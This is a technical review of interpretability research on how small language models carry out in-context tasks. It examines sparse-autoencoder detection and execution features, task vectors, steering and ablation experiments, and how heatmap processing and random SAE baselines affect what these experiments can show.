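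### Do they detect a task or a type of answer?

Detection features seem to respond to a type of word, although their name suggests that they recognise a completed task, such as a country followed by its capital. In the 2024 experiments, the detector for the country-to-capital task was active on the names of capitals in texts that never mentioned the countries. The country detector is likewise active on "Bulgaria's president", which contains no landmark or city for which "Bulgaria" would be the answer. The researchers suggested that the features often represent something broader than the task, such as "the most fitting capital in this context".

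Antonyms are different, because "insoluble" completes a pair only if "soluble" came before it, so detector 11050 needs some information about the earlier word. The translation detector 31123 may also respond to a relation, since the passages it activates on give a foreign phrase and then its English meaning. But a simpler description, such as "English in brackets after foreign text", would also fit those passages.

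For many of the 23 tasks, a detector would only need to respond to the type of answer, since the query determines which answer of that type is correct. The three list tasks are harder because the first, second and last elements of a list are all of the same type. A detector that separates these tasks would need to compare the output with the input.

Bakalova and colleagues let the final separator read the outputs of mismatched demonstrations, such as "France → London" and "Canada → Beijing", where the output has the right type but the wrong relation to the input. The model failed in four of the five tasks, including country to capital, but kept more than 90% of its accuracy in the fifth, which matches athletes with their sports. So in Gemma 2 2B the output tokens usually carry information about the relation between input and output, and a capital detector like the one in Gemma 1 2B can't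 fully explain how the model detects the task.

For countries, the model often answered with the wrong capital. It had apparently learned from the mismatched outputs that the answer should be a capital, which is what a capital detector would supply, but it hadn't learned the rule. A mismatched pair such as "France → London" may also count as evidence for some odd rule about capitals, so the failures don't prove that the model needs a positive signal for "capital of". They do show that the model detects, at the output tokens, whether a pair matches.

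Cheng and Zhang (2026) go further in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, arguing that output tokens encode only a template for the answer's format. In Llama-3.2-3B, they replaced the states at all the output tokens of one task with average states from another. When the original task was to repeat a word and the new states came from an uppercase task, the model switched to uppercase 94% of the time. But the mean transfer rate over 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%, and adding a full stop to the uppercase answers prevented any transfer between two versions of the same task.

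This is weaker evidence than the experiment with mismatched pairs. Most of the 56 figures are based on ten test inputs each, and an average state may fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to what it encodes, such as differences in the number of tokens in the answers. Gemma 2 2B's failure on "France → London" is also hard to reconcile with a pure format template, because the pair's format is normal.

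Some detectors in Gemma 1 2B are narrower than a type. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that for certain tasks, several token-level features, such as one for journalists, shared the detection and did not merge into a single detector before the execution features became active. They attribute this to the limited expressivity of their SAEs. They may be right, but a larger dictionary would not necessarily help, because it could also contain separate features for singers, lawyers and so on. Alternatively, the model may have no general detector for professions, and the heads may collect whatever the individual words have in common.

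Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that discrete detection and execution features depend on the model recognising a familiar task rather than learning a new one. They found clearer features for some tasks than for others, but they didn't check whether the tasks with clearer features were more common in the training data.

### How several demonstrations combine

Bakalova and colleagues criticise the method behind the antonym circuit because it pools all the demonstrations, which hides whether the third one adds anything to the first two.

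Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took function vectors apart by demonstration, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked the final separator's attention to every demonstration except one and recorded the output of the function vector heads. Doing this for each demonstration in turn gave a set of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. They then looked for fixed weights, the same for all prompts in a batch, such that

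$$v \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

where $v$ is the function vector of the whole prompt. The fit was close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. When they inserted the weighted sum into zero-shot prompts, it recovered most of the effect of the real function vector.

This fits well with detectors that each send an additive contribution to the arrow. Additive contributions would also explain why a single demonstration matters so little. In Cheng and Zhang's five-demonstration experiments, replacing the state at the last demonstration never switched the task, and zeroing it in a middle layer did no harm. Steering on the single token "Y" can still work in Gemma 1 2B because the prompt has no real demonstrations to outweigh it. However, execution features have thresholds, so their activations needn't add up even if their inputs do.

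The weights also don't explain everything, because demonstrations influence one another. Some English verbs have the same form in the present and the past, so "put → put" could belong to a past-tense task or a copying task. In prompts with ten demonstrations, of which three were unambiguous, those three got 32% of the heads' attention when the demonstrations could not attend to each other, about their proportional share, and 61% when they could. The quality of the function vector improved mostly because queries and keys matched better, and only irregularly because of changes in the values. An experiment with fixed attention patterns, like the one on detectors, cannot measure the improvement from better-matched queries and keys.

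Bakalova and colleagues found the same dependence by forcing Gemma 2 2B to process each demonstration separately before combining them. The restricted model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three of the five tasks but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capitals. On past-tense prompts where seven of ten verbs were ambiguous, it got 56% right, compared with 95% for the full model. The full model resolved the ambiguity by changing how it represented the unambiguous demonstrations, so it represented "walk → walked" differently if "put → put" came before it.

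A detector's activation on the second or third output may therefore depend on the whole prompt so far, not just the pair that output completes. One could test this by measuring the antonym detector on "small" in "big → small", once after "hot → cold" and once after "hot → warm". If the activation is the same both times, the feature responds to the pair alone.

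## How cleanly do tasks separate into features?

Calling feature 11618 "the antonym feature" implies that it belongs to antonyms and none of the other 22 tasks. If tasks separated completely into features, each task would have exactly one feature, adding that feature would help only that task, and removing it would disable only that task. A model could meet one of these conditions without the others. For example, antonyms might have three features that help with no other task, but removing any one might do little damage because the other two would remain.

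### Adding features

Kharlapenko and colleagues added each execution feature to zero-shot prompts for every task and plotted a heatmap of each feature's effect on each task. The tasks separate fairly cleanly. Most features in the heatmap help exactly one task, and those with a strong effect on one task generally do little for unrelated tasks. The exceptions are similar tasks, such as translations, where the features from one task at least partly help the others.

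The heatmap for detection features follows the same pattern. It includes only the strongest detector for each task, so it can show whether a detector affects other tasks, but not whether a task has a second detector.

A heatmap can look clean even when many tasks share features, because most pairs of tasks are unrelated. With 23 tasks, the heatmap has 506 cells that pair one task's feature with a different task, and only 30 of them pair two translation tasks. If those 30 cells showed full sharing and the rest showed none, 94% of the 506 would be blank, but the six translation tasks, about a quarter of the 23, would have no feature of their own.

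### How processing makes the heatmap cleaner

The published heatmap doesn't show the raw effects. Its starting point is the loss ratio $M(t, f)$ from the steering experiments. A lower ratio is better, but the heatmap gives higher values to larger improvements, so the calculation must reverse the ratio at some point. In terms of the improvement $1 - M$, the processing comes to this:

1. Replace every negative improvement with zero, so that a harmful feature looks the same as one with no effect.
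2. Within each task, rescale the improvements so that the worst feature scores 0 and the best scores 1:

$$S(t,f) = \frac{I(t,f) - \min_{f'} I(t,f')}{\max_{f'} I(t,f') - \min_{f'} I(t,f')}$$

where $I$ is the improvement after the first step.

3. Set every score below 0.2 to zero.
4. Leave out features whose highest score on any task is low.

The following example uses invented ratios for three features and two tasks:

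| Feature | Ratio on antonyms | Ratio on second list item | Score on antonyms | Score on second list item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.80 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2.50 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

In the processed scores, A appears specific to antonyms, B appears specific to the list task, and C is missing from the figure. But judging by the ratios, B hardly helps with the list task. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.001, adding B would raise it to only 0.0013. B helps slightly more with antonyms, but A helps so much more that B's rescaled score there is 0.08, which the third step sets to zero. The figure also doesn't show that A almost doubles the loss on the list task or that C harms both tasks.

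The rescaling gives each task's best feature a score of 1, even if that feature helps only a little. The cutoff of 0.2 is also relative to the best feature. If that feature lowers the loss by 60%, the heatmap hides any feature that lowers it by less than 12%. These steps make each task's best feature easier to find, but they also make the features look more specific than they are.

### The unprocessed effects

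Kharlapenko and colleagues also published a version of the figure without rescaling or clipping. From it, they found that only a few features in a task vector help much with that vector's own task. The processed figure tends to leave out weaker, less specific features, so the claim that most features help exactly one task applies to the stronger features in a cleaned task vector, not to all of them.

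The heatmap of relative changes in loss in Kharlapenko's 2024 forum post, measured at a steering strength of 20, shows that some features did harm, raising the loss several times over. The largest increase was 3.5, meaning a loss 4.5 times as high as without steering, though the colour scale stops at 1. For an answer with an initial probability of 0.1, this would lower the probability to about 0.00003. Some clipping is hard to avoid in such a figure, because the loss can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit.

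A feature can be specific to one task and still harm performance on others. If a feature makes the model produce antonyms, adding it to "France →" should make "Paris" less likely. But a vector that simply disrupts the model would do the same. A query that suits both tasks, such as "hot →" in the English-to-French task, could distinguish the two. A working antonym feature should make "chaud" less likely and "cold" more likely. A feature that only makes "chaud" less likely is probably just disruptive.

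The common strength of 15 in the later experiments may also affect how specific the features look, because a feature that helps one task at 15 might help a second task at 25. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly one has to steer with different SAE features before the model's behaviour changes, using strengths of up to 20 on its own scale. In a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 needed a strength above 20, compared with 46% at layer 36. Kharlapenko and colleagues avoided this variation between layers by using execution features from a single layer, but features within a layer can differ too.

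The strong features of Gemma 1 2B still largely meet the requirement that a feature help only its own task, except among groups of related tasks. Clipping in the processed heatmap hides harm, but a feature that helped many tasks nearly as much as their best features do would still be visible.

### Features that several tasks share

One execution feature can serve translation into English from French, Spanish and Italian equally well, because the prompt already shows the source language. In "bonjour →", for example, the only missing information is that the English meaning comes next. Feature 5579, which signals a translation into English, doesn't seem to depend on the source language, since its published examples include Spanish, Japanese and Arabic expressions.

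Translation out of English also requires a target language, which feature 26987, the signal for a switch out of English, doesn't supply. (One sentence in the paper assigns the English-to-foreign feature to translation into English, but the captions of the examples and the 2024 post both support the arrangement given here.)

The evidence that other features supply the language is weaker. Kharlapenko describes the features found alongside 26987 in cleaned task vectors as ones "that activate on any foreign texts". If that is literally true, they couldn't distinguish French from Spanish. The earlier work on Phi-3 found a better candidate in the English-to-French vector, a feature whose published example is a French passage about copper and vanadium. A direct test would be to add both feature 26987 and a French feature to "hello →", then replace the French feature with a Spanish one. If the explanation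 is right, the answer should change from "bonjour" to "hola".

If the features do combine in this way, the translation tasks can share them, so there can be fewer features than tasks. The six translation tasks would need five features: one for translating into English, one for translating out of it, and three for the languages. With 20 foreign languages, there would be 40 tasks but only 22 features. Having a separate feature for each task would better meet the one-feature requirement, but it would take up more of the dictionary, and we would learn less about what the tasks have in common.

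A shared feature may also be broader than the group of tasks in which it appears. One of the Phi-3 features from the Spanish-to-English vector was active in the phrase "To compute the norm (also known as the magnitude)", which contains no foreign words. That feature may signal that the text is about to restate something, with translation as one case.

Feature 13458, the profession feature that also helps with other facts about people, is harder to interpret. Three tasks in the test set start from a person and require naming the profession, the language or, for football players, the position. In the published examples, the feature is mostly active between a name and a description of the person, as in "Faruq Hassan, Poet and critic". Such descriptions often begin with a nationality, as in "a French novelist", and "French" is also a language. A football player's position can be a description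 too. So the feature might promote the words that typically follow a person's name, which would happen to include answers to all three tasks.

This kind of overlap would differ from the one between translation tasks. Feature 26987 seems to supply a step that three tasks share, whereas feature 13458 might only make a broad set of words more likely. To check, one could add feature 13458 to a person's name and see whether it raises the probabilities of that person's language and profession more than those of other languages and professions.

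### Subtracting features

If execution features separated cleanly in both directions, subtracting the antonym feature from a few-shot prompt should impair antonyms and leave the other tasks intact. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this with every feature from the cleaned task vectors, using 16 few-shot prompts for each task. The change at every arrow was

$$h \to h - \alpha\, d_f$$

They measured accuracy instead of loss because a strong enough push in any direction will damage a model, and the loss can keep rising after the answers are wrong. Lowering the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.000001 triples the loss, from 4.6 to 13.8, but the model would probably answer wrongly in both cases. Accuracy can't fall below zero, which limits how much this damage can dominate the results.

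No single strength suited all the features, so the researchers tried several between 1 and 30. For each feature, they chose a strength that lowered accuracy by at least 0.1 on at least one task and used that strength on all tasks.

Some execution features had the expected effect, but specificity was low overall and unrelated features caused damage. On this evidence, single features don't meet the third requirement.

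This failure is less informative than it seems, though, because of how the strength is chosen. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with any task. Subtracting it at a strength of 5 or 10 does no damage, but at 30 it reduces accuracy on several tasks by 0.1 or more. The procedure would then choose 30 and show the feature as having broad effects. Because the procedure looks for a strength that does damage, we should expect some irrelevant features to show large effects. Subtracting a random direction, with its strength chosen in the same way, would show how much of the damage is specific to the features.

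### Why adding and subtracting can disagree

Even with a better choice of strength, the two experiments need not give matching results. The prompt "fast →" contains the query but not the task, so adding a feature that supplies the task at the arrow can help a lot. Adding a feature for the list format or the arrow itself helps little, because the prompt already has an arrow. A few-shot prompt contains everything the model needs, and losing any necessary part can cause a wrong answer. A format feature may therefore have no effect when added to the first prompt but cause many errors when subtracted from the few-shot prompt. If all 23 tasks depend on the same format, subtracting the feature will harm performance on all of them.

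Subtracting a direction also differs from removing a feature. Suppose the antonym feature has an activation of 5 on the arrows of antonym prompts and 0 on those of capital prompts. Setting the feature to zero would change only the antonym prompts, but subtracting its direction at a strength of 20 shifts both kinds of prompt by the same amount, to about −15 and −20. SAE activations are never negative in ordinary text, so in both cases later layers receive a state that rarely or never occurs otherwise.

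Overlap between directions makes this worse. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.1, subtracting one of them at a strength of 30 reduces the stream's component along the other by 3. That would turn the other feature off if it had an activation of 4 and a threshold of 1.8. A small overlap that hardly matters at low strengths can therefore affect unrelated features at high strengths.

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) also reports that negative features were less reliable than positive ones, though the aim was to induce a behaviour rather than disable one. The method builds steering vectors from SAE features for behaviours such as anger and praise. It at first included both negative and positive features, but the negative ones often made performance worse and gave inconsistent results across the nine behaviours tested,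 so the final version leaves them out.

A feature can also be good at producing an effect without being important to how the model normally produces it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly reflect the model's input, from output features, which mainly affect its output. Steering with input features has little meaningful effect on the text, while output features steer better and produce more fluent text. Selecting features on this basis made SAE steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. For in-context tasks, this means the feature that best induces a task may not be the one whose removal hurts it most.

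*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that steering researchers tend to assume that a model's behaviour determines a unique steering direction, and that the effect of adding this direction reflects its real causal role. The subtraction results are what one would expect if some execution features can induce a task but aren't necessary for it.

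### Removing a task's circuit

The circuit experiments provide a better test of removal because they set features to zero instead of making them negative. For each task, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the nodes with the largest indirect effects, one by one, until the circuit's faithfulness on that task fell to 0.3. They then removed the same nodes while the model performed each of the other tasks, and measured faithfulness again.

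In the earlier worked example, the full model scores −1 and the model without any nodes scores −6, so the procedure would stop at −4.5. At that score, the probability has fallen from 0.37 to 0.011, so the target task is severely damaged.

Removing a task's circuit mostly impaired only that task. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, such as different translation tasks. Removing the circuit for naming a person's language also impaired naming a location's language, and vice versa. These two tasks take different kinds of input but have the same kind of answer, which would fit with features that represent the kind of answer rather than a conversion from input to output.

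Removing one task's top nodes damaged mostly that task, although these circuits probably also contain features for the list format, and error nodes are present for every task. If these shared nodes had the largest indirect effects, removing them would have damaged all the tasks. So either the top nodes are fairly specific to their task, or the other tasks can work without the ones they share.

Some of the specificity comes from the method itself. Setting a feature to zero has no effect on a prompt where the feature is already inactive, so removing the antonym feature can't harm a capital prompt where it never activates. Inactivity on other tasks is part of what specificity means, but it also helps explain why zero ablation gives a much cleaner result than subtraction, which affects a prompt whether or not the feature is active there.

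The experiment removes a whole set of nodes across eight layers, and breaking a task in Gemma 1 2B generally took several hundred removals. Removing a task's circuit mostly disables only that task, with exceptions for related tasks, but these results don't show whether the same is true of single features. One could test this by setting the antonym feature to zero at every arrow, without subtracting anything further, and measuring accuracy on all 23 tasks.

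Two circuits can also share nodes and still pass this test. If a node matters a lot for antonyms but only slightly for plurals, removing it will mainly affect antonyms. The pairwise results show how much one task's performance depends on another task's most important nodes, not how many nodes the two circuits share.

### Several features for one task

The first requirement, one feature for each task, is the hardest to assess. In the 2024 experiments, most tasks had a single feature that greatly lowered the loss. In their later paper, Kharlapenko and colleagues report often seeing several competing execution and detection features, though these remained highly task-specific. They compare this to how language models can often compensate for a missing component, which they consider a common pattern.

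Compensation would explain why the model can still do a task after one of its features is removed, but not why the task has several features. They could be duplicates that do the same job on the same prompts. Or each could handle a different part of the task, with one antonym feature for adjectives such as "hot" and another for prepositions such as "above". Duplicates would be active on the same arrows, whereas different specialised features would be active depending on the query. Removing a specialised feature should also stop the model from answering certain queries, while removing a duplicate should have little effect on any.

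The number of features also depends on the SAE. Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B with two dictionaries, one of about 16,000 features and one of about 65,000. The cleaned task vectors from the larger dictionary seemed to contain more features with a strong effect on their task. This is consistent with feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one general feature into several narrower ones.

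Another possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ was too low for the larger dictionary. A low penalty lets cleaning keep features it would otherwise remove, even if the model represents the task in the same way. To separate the two explanations, one could adjust the penalty until steering works equally well with both dictionaries, then compare how many strong features remain.

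A dictionary may also lack a general feature because it represents the model's states too poorly. The researchers suspect this happened with the profession detectors in Gemma 1 2B. The number of features therefore doesn't directly measure how many parts the model itself uses.

Treating each task as having one feature is therefore a fair approximation for many of the 23 tasks, because one feature usually has a larger effect than the others when added. It doesn't hold in general, because tasks often have several competing features and translation out of English seems to need at least two features working together.

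## Do the features carry out the task or only accompany it?

A feature can be active every time a model performs a task without contributing to the answer. It may only reflect the layout of the prompt. Task vector cleaning kept the execution features in Gemma 1 2B because of their effect on the loss, so there was already some evidence that they contribute. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026) instead selects features only for being reliably active during a task, then removes them to test whether the model was using them.

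The features come from the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The *ReLU* SAE keeps every positive activation, and a training penalty makes most activations zero. The *TopK* SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The *Matryoshka* SAE also keeps only the largest activations, and it consists of nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has to reconstruct the input reasonably well by itself.

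### Four tasks and a selection rule

| Task | What the prompt contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | random words, including "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", and at the end "attorney impair georgia all berry" | enlarged |
| Word content | demonstrations that give lists with "produce" and "smell" the label "find", then a new list with both words in it | find |
| Fictional rules | demonstrations that every "storpist" is a "stopin", then a new character who is a storpist | stopin |
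| Translation | English words with their German translations, then "apple" | Apfel |

In the first three tasks, the answer exists only in the prompt. Only translation resembles the Gemma 1 2B tasks, where the prompt shows what to do and the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

For each task, the researchers built 1,000 *prompt families*, each combining a fixed template and either a fixed set of demonstrations or a fixed rule with 50 different queries. They kept only examples the model answered correctly. They then selected every feature that met two conditions at the final token. Over all the examples together, it had to be active at least 90% of the time. It also had to reach that same rate within individual families, in no fewer than nine out of ten of them. The second condition excludes features that depend on particular families. For instance, a feature that is active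 on every query in 880 families but on only a third of the queries in the other 120 is active on 92% of all examples. It is still excluded, because only 88% of the families meet the 90% threshold.

The rule selected between 4 and 78 features, depending on the task and the SAE.

### What happens without these features

The researchers removed each set as a whole at the final token. They encoded the residual stream, set the chosen features to zero, decoded the result, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The reconstruction error therefore can't account for any loss of accuracy. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, made up of other features with a similar frequency and average strength. Accuracy before removal was 100% by construction. Each cell gives the accuracy afterwards, with the number of features removed and the average for the controls in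 brackets:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (5; 98.3%) | 65.1% (5; 95.7%) | 64.3% (4; 95.8%) |
| Word content | 76.5% (25; 93.4%) | 18.4% (9; 93.6%) | 19.9% (14; 94.7%) |
| Fictional rules | 71.3% (78; 94.4%) | 47.1% (22; 95.7%) | 17.9% (20; 92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (27; 98.7%) | 72.9% (14; 98.2%) | 66.0% (16; 97.5%) |

In all 12 cases the selected features mattered more than the controls, often by a wide margin, so the features contribute to the answers as sets. As the researchers note, this doesn't show that each feature in a set is necessary.

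The controls also can't match the selected features exactly. The selection rule includes every feature that meets the 90% conditions, so a control feature must be active less often or less evenly across families, and removing it will sometimes change nothing. This is very unlikely to explain the gap of 75 percentage points for word content with the TopK SAE, but it could matter for copying with the ReLU SAE, where the gap is 2.6 points.

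Removing five features on the copying task lowered performance by 4.3 points with the ReLU SAE and 34.9 points with the TopK SAE, although the model and layer were the same. How much a model seems to rely on a few features therefore depends partly on the SAE used.

### Task features or format features?

The selection rule doesn't require a feature to be inactive on other tasks, so a dense feature would pass, as would one that responds to the colon after "German" at the end of a translation prompt. Because such features might be necessary for a correct answer, the ablations can't distinguish them from features that represent the task.

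Many of the selected features recur across tasks. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets as the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one. In the TopK SAE, the overlap between copying (five features) and word content (nine features) was 0.40, which means that four of the five copying features were also in the word content set. In the Matryoshka SAE, word content shared eight of its 14 features with translation (an overlap of 0.36) and eight with fictional rules (0.31).

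The largest overlap in the ReLU SAE was 0.13, between word content and fictional rules, and the researchers take this as a sign that ReLU features are less often shared. But these sets have 25 and 78 features, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.32. An overlap of 0.13 means they share about 12 features, nearly half the word content set.

The researchers suggest that the shared features support a computation common to in-context tasks, such as looking up something earlier in the prompt. The features could instead represent something simpler, such as that the prompt is repetitive or that an answer comes next. One test would be to keep the prompt's layout but make the task impossible, for example by ending a copying prompt with words that haven't occurred before. A feature for finding the earlier occurrence should then become less active, while a feature for the format should not. Another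 test would be to remove the word content features while the model translates, as Kharlapenko's group did with whole circuits.

The same rule probably excludes the kind of feature that was most useful in earlier experiments. Each translation family has its own source and target language, so a feature that means "German comes next" would be inactive in families with another target and would fail the 90% condition. In Gemma 1 2B, features of this kind seem to supply the target language. The two papers may therefore describe largely different features, general ones in Gemma 2 2B and more specific ones in Gemma 1 2B.

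### Do the effects point the same way?

The second half of *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* asks whether a feature has the same effect every time. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The researchers remove one feature in up to 64 contexts and record how all the logits change:

$$\Delta^{(c)} = \text{logits without the feature} - \text{logits with it}$$

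Here $c$ stands for the context. Each $\Delta^{(c)}$ is a vector with one entry per token. To see whether these vectors point the same way, the researchers average the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\left(\Delta^{(a)}, \Delta^{(b)}\right)$$

If $C$ is at least 0.8, they say the feature has a single fixed direction. Otherwise they look for looser patterns, such as two opposite directions, a few clusters, or effects that all lie in a space of at most eight dimensions.

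Take two invented features and a vocabulary of three words, "enlarged", "river" and "seven", which are the correct answers to three copying prompts in that order. These are the changes in the three logits when each feature is removed:

| Feature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−2, 0, 0) | (−3, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Q | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | 0 |

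Feature P always promotes "enlarged", which helps with one prompt in three. Feature Q promotes the correct answer every time, as a feature that supports copying should, but by this measure its effects across prompts have nothing in common. With 64 prompts and 64 different answers, Q's effects would span 64 dimensions, so it wouldn't match any of the looser patterns either.

The 12 sets contain 239 features in total, counting a feature again for each task that shares it. Their effects fell into these groups:

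| Pattern | Features |
|---|---|
| None that the method could define | 159 |
| Diffuse, spread over many dimensions | 74 |
| Confined to a space of a few dimensions | 3 |
| One fixed direction | 3 |

Of the 80 classified features, 74 have diffuse effects. Three features have a fixed direction, two from the fictional rules and one from word content. The method could not classify two thirds of all the features, and the researchers warn against extending their conclusions to these.

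For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on factual features from an editing test, in which transferring features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about it. They call the factual features *value-like*, because they stand for a piece of information, and the in-context features *pointer-like*, because they stand for an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of the factual features with enough data had effects in a low-dimensional space, but only 25 out of 10,632 had a fixed direction, a smaller share than among the in-context features. Fixed directions seem to be rare whatever the feature represents, so their rarity is little evidence about in-context tasks in particular.

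The difference in the looser patterns may also result from how the features were selected. A factual feature for France is presumably active mostly where France is relevant, so the likely answers hardly vary. The in-context features had to be active on nearly all prompts, so the correct answers varied, and the effects of a feature like Q had to vary with them.

Two other properties of the measure could make effects look more diffuse than they are. First, it includes every token in a vocabulary of about 256,000, so tiny, irrelevant shifts can determine the direction of the change. For example, if removing a feature lowers the correct answer's logit by 2 and shifts every other logit by 0.01, the correct answer contributes 4 to the squared length of the change and the rest contribute about 26. Second, the measure ignores the size of each effect, so a context where removal changes almost nothing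 counts as much as one where it changes the answer.

### A fixed push or an instruction to later layers

These results appear at first to conflict with the experiments in which a single execution feature made the correct answer more probable. Those experiments added one fixed vector, so one might expect it to have one fixed effect on the output.

A vector that directly raised the logit of "cold" would do so after both "hot →" and "fast →". But if the vector means "the opposite comes next", later layers have to combine it with the query, so the same fixed direction in layer 12 raises "cold" after "hot →" and "slow" after "fast →". Kharlapenko and colleagues measured the loss on whichever answer was correct, so a feature like Q would do well in their experiments.

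The two sets of results are therefore compatible. If later layers use a feature as an instruction, removing it should have diffuse effects. But the effects would be equally diffuse if removing the feature merely disrupted the model in a different way each time, so the results don't confirm the instruction interpretation. Measuring how each feature's removal changes the correct answer's logit relative to the others could distinguish the two explanations, because a feature used as an instruction should support the correct answer in most contexts. The joint ablations suggest that some of the features do this, but they don't show which ones.

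The July paper draws the stronger conclusion that fixed vectors may be insufficient for controlling operations such as copying. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the geometry. As the paper points out, removing a feature always changes layer 12 along the same direction, and later layers produce the varied effects. Adding a fixed vector could produce varied effects in the same way.

The best direct evidence for the instruction reading comes from whole function vectors. Nadaf found vectors that steered well even though the words they most promoted were incoherent. One objection is that the model's final step may be a poor tool for reading middle layers. To test this, he looked at cases where steering worked but the answer could not be recovered from any layer of the unsteered model using the final step. Adding a small learned correction for each layer removed the discrepancy in only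 one of 14 cases. A more powerful method, training a small network to find the answer, succeeded in five of ten. So in some cases the answer was already present in a form that the final step could not decode, but in others none of these methods found it.

Nadaf also read the intermediate layers after steering. In the same difficult cases, the vectors for Llama and Gemma barely changed the readings, even though the models gave the right answers. If the vectors had pushed directly on the output words, the readings should have shown it, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and the push would stay in it. In Mistral, another family of open models, the readings changed by as much as 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea that the vectors act as instructions therefore fits some model families better than others.

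If a vector works as an instruction, it selects something that later layers can already do, so it doesn't carry out the task in the strict sense. This fits the correlations mentioned earlier (0.72 to 0.87) between how well Nadaf's vectors steered a model and how well the model did without them. For naming the category that a thing belongs to, the vectors reached 90.2% accuracy in the base version of Gemma 2 9B but 8.5% in that of Llama 3.1 8B. The method was the same, so the difference probably lies in what the later layers of each model can do.

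All of this is about whole vectors, so applying it to single execution features is an inference. That inference seems reasonable for the antonym feature, which has to work with any adjective, but a feature for capitals could still mostly just make the names of capitals more likely.

### Why removal can't replace addition

The July paper only removed features, whereas the single-feature experiments in Gemma 1 2B added them. For three of the July tasks, adding a feature to a prompt without demonstrations couldn't work, because an internal vector for "apply the rule" can't supply the fact that a storpist is a stopin if that fact isn't in the prompt. In these tasks a feature can at most help the model use the information in the prompt, so removal is the natural test.

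Translation allows both tests. One could add each selected translation feature to a prompt that contains only "apple" and measure whether "Apfel" becomes more likely. I expect few would help, since the rule favours features that don't specify the language. One could also remove the execution features that cleaning finds, one at a time and in many contexts, and measure whether their effects on the logits are diffuse. Neither group did this, so no feature is yet known to pass both tests.

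### Features that only accompany the computation

In one setting, SAE features tracked a task without helping to carry it out. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, trained small transformers on 32-token inputs with special markers before some of the numbers. The model had to add the marked numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 8. For example, if the marked numbers are 5, 6 and 1 and the divisor is 8, the sum is 12 and the answer is 4.

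Of several hundred SAE features, three to five correlated strongly with properties such as the number of markers or their positions. Setting these features to zero barely lowered the model's accuracy. The effect was largest early in training, when the model was still bad at the task, and negligible later. Xu concludes that the features encode routine details, such as where the markers are, while the addition itself is spread across the model in a way single features don't capture.

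The ablations don't establish the second part of that conclusion. The "execution manifold" of the title is the space of three or four dimensions within which the 16,384 weights in each attention matrix mostly moved during training. It describes how the model learned, whereas SAE features describe its activations on a given input. Ablation may also have had little effect because other features carried the same information.

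Two differences limit what this means for language models. The clearest results come from models without MLPs. The low-dimensional pattern disappeared when Xu added MLPs, and Gemma has one in every layer. More importantly, Xu's models learn a single task during training, so they don't have to identify the task from the prompt. An execution feature in Gemma distinguishes antonyms from translation and many other tasks. We shouldn't expect to find such a feature in a model that only does modular addition.

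Here too, a strong correlation with a task isn't evidence of a causal role. The in-context features in Gemma 2 2B were also chosen for their activity alone, but in most cases removing them did far more damage than removing Xu's features. They therefore do more than accompany the task, which seems to be all that Xu's features do.

### Would random features do as well?

These tests compare features within the same trained SAE, so they don't show whether the training was necessary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained SAEs with SAEs in which one part stayed random. Some of its experiments use the same layer of Gemma 2 2B as the July paper.

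They built three such baselines. In one, the feature directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder is trained. In another, the encoder weights are random, so each feature's response to a text is largely random, and the directions are trained. In the third, the directions start random and can change during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

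The table shows results for one type of SAE in layer 12, with about 160 active features per token. *Probing* measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a profession, and *editing* is the Paris and Tokyo test described above.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
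| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features of each SAE and then use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the SAE whose directions stayed close to their random starting values. A readable label, including one for an execution feature, is therefore weak evidence that the feature corresponds to something in the model.

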